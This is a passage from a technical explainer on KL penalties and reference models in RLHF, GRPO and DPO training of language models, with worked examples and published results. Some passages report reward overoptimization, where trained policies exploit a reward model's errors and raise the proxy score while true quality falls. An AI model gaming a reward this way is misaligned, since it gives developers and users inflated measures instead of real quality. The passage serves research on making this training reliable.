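The ranking changes when the estimators are used in the loss. The reference is fixed, so differentiating k1 leaves only the gradient of ln π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so k1 adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives ln(π/π_ref) times the gradient of ln π, the same term k1 contributes when it is in the reward. Tang and Munos show that differentiating k3 gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL to the reference, KL(π_ref‖π).

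The forward KL has a different optimum, which Tang and Munos give as β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three answers with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the target π* at β = 1 was 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The forward-KL optimum is 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The best answer gets more than twice its share under π*, while B, with a reward of 1, gets less than its share under the reference, because this formula raises only the answers whose reward exceeds the policy's own average reward.

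Long responses add another difficulty. An early token determines which later positions the policy reaches, and so affects the later penalties. An estimator placed in the loss token by token leaves out this effect and gives at best part of the gradient. Placing k1 in the reward avoids the problem if the update for each token counts the penalties that follow it. Applying k2 to the log-ratio of the whole response also avoids it. Doing the same with k3 is dangerous because ρ can be huge. If a response is 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, ρ is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares all three estimators at the level of the whole response, in models that fill in text in parallel rather than from left to right. Only k2 was stable, while rare, enormous spikes in k3 derailed training.

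### What happens when the estimator is wrong

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, with five responses per problem. They used the initial model as the reference and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tested the trained models on two sets of math problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, and averaged the results over three training seeds.

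The results largely matched the algebra. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at β = 1. The stable k1 runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected, since the penalty's gradient averages to zero.

The two remaining combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both trained stably, but k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on math and 19% on the science questions for Qwen. For Llama, the gains were 16% on math and 4% on science. In a further Qwen run, adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient, beat k3 in the loss too.

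This comparison may overstate the benefit of a correct gradient. The same β doesn't restrain the model equally under two different divergences, and in both setups a smaller β gave better scores. Shah and colleagues found that the runs with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, so part of their disadvantage could come from stronger restraint. They say their measurements don't explain the gap. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best.

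The penalty was more useful when the samples were stale. Large training systems often run asynchronously to save time, with one set of machines generating responses from an older copy of the policy while another set updates the current one. Shah and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training without a penalty was unstable. With β = 0.005, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it, even though neither gives an exactly correct gradient on stale samples.

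### GRPO has a different fixed point

The k3 estimator is commonly used in the loss because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, uses it there. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both the division and the form of the penalty change the policy that training would converge to.

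For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. Dividing the reward by it has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so the penalty is effectively weaker, and it weakens further as the policy becomes more certain. Mroueh works out the consequence for a version of GRPO with the exact KL(π‖π_ref) as its penalty. The final success rate p* satisfies

p*/(1 − p*) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp( 1 / (β · √(p*(1 − p*) + ε)) ),

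where p_ref is the reference's success rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without the normalization, the last factor would be exp(1/β). Since p* appears on both sides, one finds it by starting from p_ref and substituting repeatedly. At β = 1, a reference that succeeds 20% of the time leads to 40% under the ordinary objective and 68% under this one. If the reference succeeds half the time, the ordinary objective gives 73%, while GRPO's success rate climbs all the way to 1.

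Mroueh proves that p* exceeds p_ref whenever p_ref is strictly between 0 and 1. If the reference never succeeds, p* is also zero. The equation can have several solutions, though, and repeated substitution doesn't always converge to one.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyzes the method with k3 in the loss, as GRPO uses it. At the fixed point, the policy multiplies the reference's probability for a response by 1/(1 − x) instead of an exponential. For large groups, x is the amount by which the response's reward exceeds the policy's average, divided by β times the standard deviation. For a question with only two possible answers, the better one gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its probability under the reference, as long as it is nonzero. At β = 1, a better answer that the reference gives one time in a million would get at least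 half the probability, compared with about three in a million under π*. At β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library at the time, the minimum is 99.8%.

In theory, GRPO's fixed point is much less sensitive to the reference than π* is. Real training can't fully benefit from this, because it would almost never sample the one-in-a-million answer. Both analyses assume exact optimization and leave out clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a response's probability.

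In Mroueh's own experiment, the trained policy fell far short of the formula's prediction. With β = 0.1, training raised the average success rate on 1,319 test questions from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e^20, or about 485 million, which implies near-certain success on any question that the reference model solves even once in a thousand attempts. The measured rates moved toward the predicted ones and then stalled. Mroueh attributes this to statistical and computational errors. The test questions were also new to the policy, so success on them depended on generalization.

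Vojnovic and Yun point out that the usual target would return if training both dropped the division by the standard deviation and multiplied k3 by the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later DeepSeek model trained with both changes, with the ratio computed for each token. According to the paper, uncorrected k3 gives very large weight to tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference, which makes training noisy and unstable. The corrected version still works token by token, so it misses how early tokens affect later penalties.

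### Without a penalty, the starting model acts as a prior

Many recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Every policy that always answers correctly then gets the same score, however it divides probability among the correct answers, so the starting model and the path of training determine which of these policies results.

The starting model π_0 conditioned on passing is the closest policy to π_0, measured by KL(π‖π_0), among all policies that always pass. The optimum of the penalized objective approaches this distribution as β shrinks toward zero. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward and no penalty converges to the always-passing policy closest to π_0 among those the model can represent. On this account, training without the penalty still has a prior, because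 the starting model takes the reference's place.

The conditions are strong. The set of representable policies must be convex, which is not generally true of neural networks, and the proof assumes that training alternates between two exact steps: keeping the samples that pass, then fitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps can lead to a different policy. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong one 0.7, with a separate adjustable score for each. Conditioning on correctness would keep the two correct answers at 2 to 1. Following the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps raises the likelier answer's score more at every step, so when the policy reaches 99% accuracy, their probabilities are 0.925 and 0.065, or about 14 to 1. This policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.35 nats, compared with 1.14 for the closest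 policy with the same accuracy. So a policy can stay near its starting model in KL and still greatly change the proportions among correct answers.

*RL's Razor* tests the broader claim that reinforcement learning leaves a model close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used either SFT or GRPO, and the GRPO runs had a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between skill at the new task and performance on unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, benchmark performance hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was math.

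To find out why, they built a small test in which a network labels images of digits and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so many different policies are perfect. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of an old task the network forgot with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), whichever training method they used. In the language models, the R² was 0.71. The best predictor was KL(π_0‖π). The theorem concerns KL(π‖π_0), which did nearly as well in the small test, with an R² of 0.93.

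They also tested two features of reinforcement learning separately: training on the policy's own samples (on-policy training) and lowering the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a method that only reinforced the policy's own correct answers stayed about as close to the initial model as GRPO did. A method that lowered the probability of another model's wrong answers drifted as SFT did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise credits on-policy data, not the KL penalty, for the resistance to forgetting. Refreshing the samples every epoch was enough to get this resistance, but sampling only from the initial model was not.

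One result from the digit test counts against the strict version of the theorem. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest perfect labeling and trained the network on it with SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore ended near the starting model, but apparently not at the nearest solution. The researchers also caution that nobody has tested the pattern on the largest models.

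Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model's predictions at only a few token positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLVR changes the predictions for relatively few tokens, mostly where the model was uncertain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares RL-trained models with their base models on math problems, giving both the same preceding text at each position. Their predictions differ most in the first few tokens and much less after that. Training mainly raised the probability of certain opening words, and giving the base version of Qwen3-14B such an opening made it nearly as accurate as the RL-trained model. We would expect this if training mostly selected among ways of answering that the base model already had.

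### Who still uses a penalty

Several prominent recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. DAPO, a widely copied 2025 variant of GRPO, removed it. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, calls this common practice and says that removing the penalty lets the policy change more freely and did not cause over-optimization or unstable training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on another open family, lists no KL regularization for any of its specialist models, including those trained fully asynchronously. This suggests that stale samples do not always require a penalty, although the recipe differs from Shah's in many other ways.

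Limited memory can also determine whether training uses the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and math problems, dropped it because the policy and the reference together did not fit in the memory of its two GPUs.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The model learns from automatic checks on reasoning tasks and from a reward model on general tasks. The original reason for a penalty still applies to the general tasks, because a reward model's scores are unreliable on unfamiliar text.

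Some specialized projects keep the penalty as a safeguard. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on a system for peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization and preserve the reference model's abilities. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalyst research, uses the penalty to prevent deteriorating language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". But its published loss function averages the k1 estimator over the tokens. If the code differentiates that formula as written, the reference model drops out of the gradient, so the penalty can't keep the policy close to it.

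Other methods keep a KL term but measure it from the policy that generated the latest samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for its GRPO baseline in experiments that train small models from scratch, where there is no earlier model to preserve. Without the term, GRPO's errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) bases a method for asynchronous training on the same choice. Such a term limits how far the policy moves in each round, but these movements can add up, so it doesn't keep the final policy close to a fixed reference.

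## The reference model inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss has no explicit KL penalty, but it uses the reference model's probabilities for every pair, and these affect how much the policy learns from each one.

### From the target distribution to a loss

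RLHF first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains a policy against it. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues merged the two steps in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They took the formula for the target distribution and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

Anyone who has the optimal policy and the reference model can work out the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

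The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which Ouyang's team also used to fit their reward model. Write y_w for the preferred (winning) response and y_l for the rejected (losing) one. The model gives the probability of this preference as

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant β · ln Z(x) cancels when we insert the formula for the reward. This is what makes the method practical, since nobody can compute Z. The last step is to put the policy under training, π, in place of π* and to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences. That means minimizing, on average over the pairs,

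L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − ln( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ] ).

The quantity β · ln(π/π_ref) replaces the reward model, and researchers call it the implicit reward. If the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover every response, and the network can fit them exactly, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is π*, the same target as in KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

DPO also inherits that target's main restriction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the minimizer gives a response in the data zero probability if and only if the reference does. Language models rarely give any response exactly zero probability, so the practical question is what happens to responses that are unlikely under the reference.

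### A low loss before the ranking flips

Rearranging the loss makes the reference's role easier to see:

L = −ln σ( β · [ m − m_ref ] ), where m = ln( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) and m_ref = ln( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ).

Here m is the policy's log-odds for the preferred response over the rejected one, and m_ref is the reference's. Training changes only m. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference's contribution as a constant offset for each example. The loss is low when m exceeds m_ref, even if m is negative, which means the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

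Suppose the reference favors the worse response 20 to 1, β = 1, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference. The last column of the table gives the weight on the pair, σ(−β · [m − m_ref]), which scales the pair's gradient.

| Policy's odds, better to worse | Loss | Preference probability from the implicit reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 (start) | 0.69 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.41 | 67% | 0.33 |
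| 1 to 2 | 0.10 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.02 |

By the third row, the loss has fallen by 86% and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly with 91% confidence. Yet the policy is still twice as likely to write the worse response, and training now pushes less than a fifth as hard to correct this as it did at first. A pair that the reference ranked correctly, at 20 to 1, would start with the same loss of 0.69 and get the same initial push.

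If c is the reference model's log-odds for the worse response over the better one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is below ln(1 + e^(−βc)). With odds of 20 to 1, c is about 3, and at β = 0.1 the ranking becomes correct at a loss of 0.55, which is easy to reach. But c compares whole responses, so it can be far larger. If the better response is 100 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by one nat, c is about 100. At β = 0.1 the ranking becomes correct only at a loss of 0.00005, and the gradient from the pair is nearly zero long before the loss gets that low.

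### Rankings that training seldom reverses

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived this condition and measured how often DPO reverses a wrong ranking. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 sampled training pairs. For Pythia, when held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

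They also worked out what perfect training would do. If a share α of raters prefers the better response, the exact solution multiplies the reference's odds for it by ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β). For the 20-to-1 pair, at β = 1 the ranking flips only if more than about 95% of raters prefer the better response. At β = 0.1, the threshold is about 57%. But most datasets record only one verdict per pair. If training treats that verdict as unanimous, α is 1 and the exact solution's odds are infinite, whatever the reference's odds. The reference then has no effect on the ranking at the exact minimum, but it has a large effect on where training stops, because it determines how soon the weight fades. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) mentions IPO, a variant that others designed to counter this tendency to overlook the KL constraint and overfit.

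Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how raters voted, to compute the share of pairs that perfect training would rank correctly. For four well-known chat models, the median across a range of β was between 93% and 99%. The models' actual ranking accuracy was 40% to 42%, which is worse than chance. Length accounts for part of the low accuracy, since preferred responses are usually longer and longer text has a lower probability. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised accuracy to 53% or 54%.

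The DPO loss can't be the whole explanation for the gap, although Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Two of the four models, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, were trained with RLHF rather than DPO, and their accuracy was about as low.

Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean a better model, either. In further runs with Pythia, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a baseline's) rose together early in training. As the policy moved farther from its starting weights, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers saw the same pattern when they multiplied the reference term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

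The DPO loss allows this kind of damage because it depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two responses, so it stays the same if the policy makes both a thousand times less likely. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO did lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the data, and the loss contains no term for those. Penalized reinforcement learning would sample such responses from the policy and penalize any drift from the reference, whereas DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the pairs in its dataset.

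### How tightly to hold the policy

Liu, Liu and Cohan studied the reference's role most directly, in a 2025 NAACL paper. They used UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 instructions with answers from various language models, scored by GPT-4. For each instruction, they took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They started from two SFT models with 7 billion parameters: mistral-7b, built on the Mistral base model, and tulu-2-7b, built on Llama 2. In the first experiments, each model served as its own reference.

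The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to about 800 instructions against GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| β | mistral-7b score | mistral-7b ranking accuracy | tulu-2-7b score | tulu-2-7b ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
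| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

Zephyr and Tulu 2, two earlier projects that trained these models with DPO, both set β to 0.1. Weaker constraints scored higher until β became too small. For tulu-2-7b, halving β from its best value of 0.02 brought the score below that of the untuned model, and halving it again ruined the output. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also did best at 0.02, though its scores ranged only from 4.75 to 5.89 before it degenerated at 0.001. The dip for mistral-7b at β = 0.05 suggests that small differences in these scores may be noise.

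Ranking accuracy, by contrast, rose steadily as β fell. This fits the condition for a flip, because training keeps adjusting a pair's probabilities for longer when β is smaller. The implicit reward ranked 72% to 78% of the pairs correctly at every β. So at β = 0.1, mistral-7b had raised the better response's odds relative to the reference in 72% of pairs, but gave that response the higher probability in only about half. At β = 0.005, the policy's rankings were the most accurate but its answers were worse, much as in Chen's experiments.

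To find out why a small β is risky, Liu and colleagues compared the tuned and reference models token by token. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, but a few changed much more. The log-probability of some fell by 10 nats on average, making them about 22,000 times less likely. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-response marker fell most. It fell further when β was smaller, so models with a small β wrote longer answers.

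The DPO loss does little to prevent such jumps because it sums log-ratios over the whole response. At β = 0.01, a shift of 10 nats on one token changes the implicit reward by only 0.1. A harmless shift of about 0.03 nats on each of 300 tokens would have the same effect on the loss.

### Without a reference, the prior is uniform

If the reference holds the policy back, one could simply delete it from the loss:

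L = −ln σ( β · ln π(y_w) − β · ln π(y_l) ).

This loss directly trains the policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Liu and colleagues prove that it corresponds to a different objective, the expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy. Entropy is the average of −ln π(y) over the policy's own responses, and it is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The policy that maximizes this objective is proportional to exp(r/β), which is the formula for π* with the same prior probability for every response.

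With N possible responses, the KL divergence of π from the uniform distribution is ln N minus the entropy of π, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing divergence from it. In the terms Jaques and colleagues used for their chat systems, the loss keeps the − ln π part of the penalty and drops the + ln π_ref part, which favors realistic text.

A uniform prior over text puts almost all its probability on the longest strings allowed, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000 times as many strings of 101 tokens as of 100. Almost all of those longest strings are gibberish. Training on a fixed set of pairs doesn't bring the model close to that prior, since it starts from a competent model and only ever raises or lowers the probability of sensible responses. But the effect of having no preference for realistic text is visible in the results for mistral-7b.

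| Training loss | Best β | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

The policy trained without a reference ranked more pairs correctly than the DPO policy but wrote answers twice as long and scored lower. It gave the end marker more extreme probabilities, which differed less between good and bad responses. It also needed a very large β, and Liu and colleagues think the entropy this adds prevents degeneration. A large β in this loss also makes training stop early. At β = 100, the weight on a pair drops below 1% once the better response is 5% more likely than the worse one.

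The last row of the table is an intermediate case, in which the reference is the probability the SFT model assigns to the response without seeing the prompt. This prior contains information about what text looks like but none about what would answer the question. Using it kept the answers to a reasonable length, but the resulting model still scored 2.6 points below DPO.

### What SimPO and ORPO use instead

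Methods without a reference model existed before this comparison, and most of them restrain the model in some other way. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that appeared at about the same time as DPO. Both widen the gap between better and worse responses and also use ordinary supervised training on a good response.

*ORPO* (2024) takes this approach further by merging SFT and preference training into one stage. Its loss has a supervised term on the preferred response and a term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses, where a probability P has odds P/(1 − P). According to the paper, a plain ratio of probabilities would suppress the tokens of rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the domain. Supervised training on preferred responses minimizes the forward KL,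 KL(data‖π), where "data" is the distribution that produced those responses, so ORPO ties the policy to its training data rather than to an earlier model.

*SimPO* (2024), by Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, has no supervised term. Its loss is

L = −ln σ( (β/|y_w|) · ln π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · ln π(y_l) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by the length, which *RainbowPO* (2024) traces to ORPO, removes the disadvantage of long responses. The target margin γ takes the place of the reference's offset, but it is the same for every pair. With typical settings of β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, the weight on a pair stays above one half until the preferred response's average log-probability per token is 0.48 nats higher than the rejected one's. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) criticizes this feature because the loss keeps pushing after the ranking is right, whether or not the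 preferred response is factually grounded.

Saving memory is a weaker reason to drop the reference than it seems. The reference and the data are both fixed, so one can compute the reference's log-probabilities before training. *SimPO* acknowledges that DPO would then need no more memory than a method without a reference, though precomputing them isn't standard practice.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that SimPO is the entropy-bonus loss with length normalization and a margin added, and stress that neither addition follows from the theory. They then tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on its own samples. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts.

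An entropy bonus mostly could not replace the KL penalty. Training with a KL penalty worked well at a learning rate of 10^(−6), but at that rate every model with an entropy bonus soon exploited the reward model's errors. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with the entropy bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version at any setting tested. These were single runs, and the middle-sized model did worse than both the others, so the effect of scale is unclear. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works because its fixed dataset and margin provide some of the restraint that a reference would. A policy that samples its own text lacks that restraint, and the uniform prior implied by an entropy bonus does not discourage strange text that scores well.

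### Does DPO still beat methods without a reference?

When Liu and colleagues tuned β, DPO also overtook ORPO, which had scored 14.7 on the same benchmark in a comparable setting. ORPO had looked better only in comparison with Zephyr's DPO model, which used β = 0.1 and scored 13.42. The lesson about tuning holds up well, but the broader conclusion that DPO is superior does not. Liu and colleagues didn't test SimPO, but two later studies did.

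Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried 0.01 and 0.1. Both used UltraFeedback prompts and started either from base models after SFT or from the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

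| Study | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 52.2 | 51.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, SFT | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, SFT | 24.3 | 30.7 |
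| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 38.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 46.0 |

SimPO clearly beat DPO on all four SFT models. The results for instruction-tuned models conflict, and the narrower search over β may have hurt DPO's results in the later study. Pan and colleagues offer another explanation for DPO's better showing in their tests. For the instruction-tuned models, they built the pairs from each model's own samples, and the two responses in a pair were closer in length than in the original data, which left less for SimPO's length normalization to correct. If this is right, much of SimPO's advantage comes from how it handles length and is weak evidence about whether a reference is useful.

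### Borrowing a stronger reference

The reference model in the DPO loss need not be the model that training starts from. Liu, Liu and Cohan kept their two starting models but used stronger references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table shows the best score over all values of β.

| Reference | Score when training mistral-7b | Score when training tulu-2-7b |
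|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral instruct | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The stronger reference helped when it came from the same family as the starting model. The strongest one made mistral-7b slightly worse than using no outside model, and the Mistral reference left tulu-2-7b below its untuned score of 8.50. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference must be compatible with the model in training. With only four combinations and no measure of compatibility to test it, this is more a hypothesis than a finding. The two models evidently did not need to share a tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into tokens, since Llama 3 and tulu-2-7b use different ones.

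The best β was 1 for both combinations that helped, 50 to 100 times the best value when each model was its own reference. The formula for the weight may explain the difference. When a model is its own reference, a large β stops training almost at once. With a different reference, the two models disagree from the start, and a large β concentrates training on the pairs where the policy's margin is smaller than the reference's. The policy then learns to match the stronger model's preferences on those pairs, which is close to imitating it. This is consistent with mistral-7b scoring just below its reference.

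Pan and colleagues confirmed the pattern without an outside model. They trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then used the result as the reference for training the original model again with DPO. Length-corrected scores rose by an average of 2.5 points over the first round, and the best β rose from 0.005–0.05 to 0.05–0.2. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because two passes of ordinary DPO on the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 35.2, while one pass with the new reference scored 39.3. In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, a DPO-trained reference had a smaller effect, raising mistral-7b's score from 16.25 to 16.75.

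### When the reference disagrees with the label

Pan and colleagues describe the reference as a "data weight adjuster". A pair gets more weight if the reference gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and less if it gives it a lower probability. They consider this useful when the reference is good, because it steers training toward examples that the model can learn and away from those that conflict with the rest. Yuan and colleagues see a defect in the same formula and call it "premature satisfaction". When the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability, the weight fades while the policy still does too, as in the 20-to-1 example.

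A better reference doesn't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that even a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO preferred the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. To fix this, they replace m_ref in the loss with zero whenever it is negative. In the 20-to-1 example at β = 1, the weight would then start at 0.95 instead of 0.50, and would fall only to 0.50 by the time the ranking flips.

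They compared this with DPO on Llama 3 8B, using the same SFT reference and β = 0.01 for both. The share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 24.3 to 28.8, still below SimPO's 30.7 on that model. Their full method, which also uses a SimPO-trained reference and a fixed margin, reached 34.7. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) moves farther from the reference by penalizing the response that the reference produces when it always picks the most likely next token, since that response may be a poor default for the prompt.

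Whether to override the reference depends on how far one trusts the labels, because a prior that slows the policy's learning from surprising labels also protects it when those labels are wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their change could amplify errors when labels are noisy and the reference correctly favored the other response. Their benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this problem, because GPT-4 supplied the scores behind the UltraFeedback labels and a version of GPT-4 also judged the final answers. A policy that matches GPT-4's judgments more closely should do better on such a test even where those judgments are mistaken.

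## What changes when the penalty is made stronger or weaker

The penalty strength β sets how much the prior counts against the reward. As β falls, the target distribution π* earns a higher average reward, but that reward is usually a proxy, such as a reward model's score. Developers care about the true reward v, the quality that the score stands for. Differentiating the formula for π* shows how v responds to a weaker penalty:

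dE[v] / d(1/β) = Cov(v, r), with responses drawn from π*.

Weakening the penalty therefore improves quality as long as better responses still tend to get higher scores among the responses π* produces. If that relationship reverses, weakening the penalty further lowers quality while the score keeps rising, which researchers call reward overoptimization. They can't tell from the formula where the reversal happens, so they look for it by experiment.

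### The overoptimization curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the reversal with human judges. Their summaries improved as the policy first moved away from the reference, then got worse as it moved further. Measuring the whole curve this way takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a second reward model. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project, and its score defined the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

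They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

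where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. According to the second formula, reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. For best-of-n the figure is 4 times. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to 10 nats.

One of their test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 samples, according to a small proxy model, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single questions are noisy, and the winner among 30,000 samples had a good gold score again.)

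Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The optimization method mattered a lot. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

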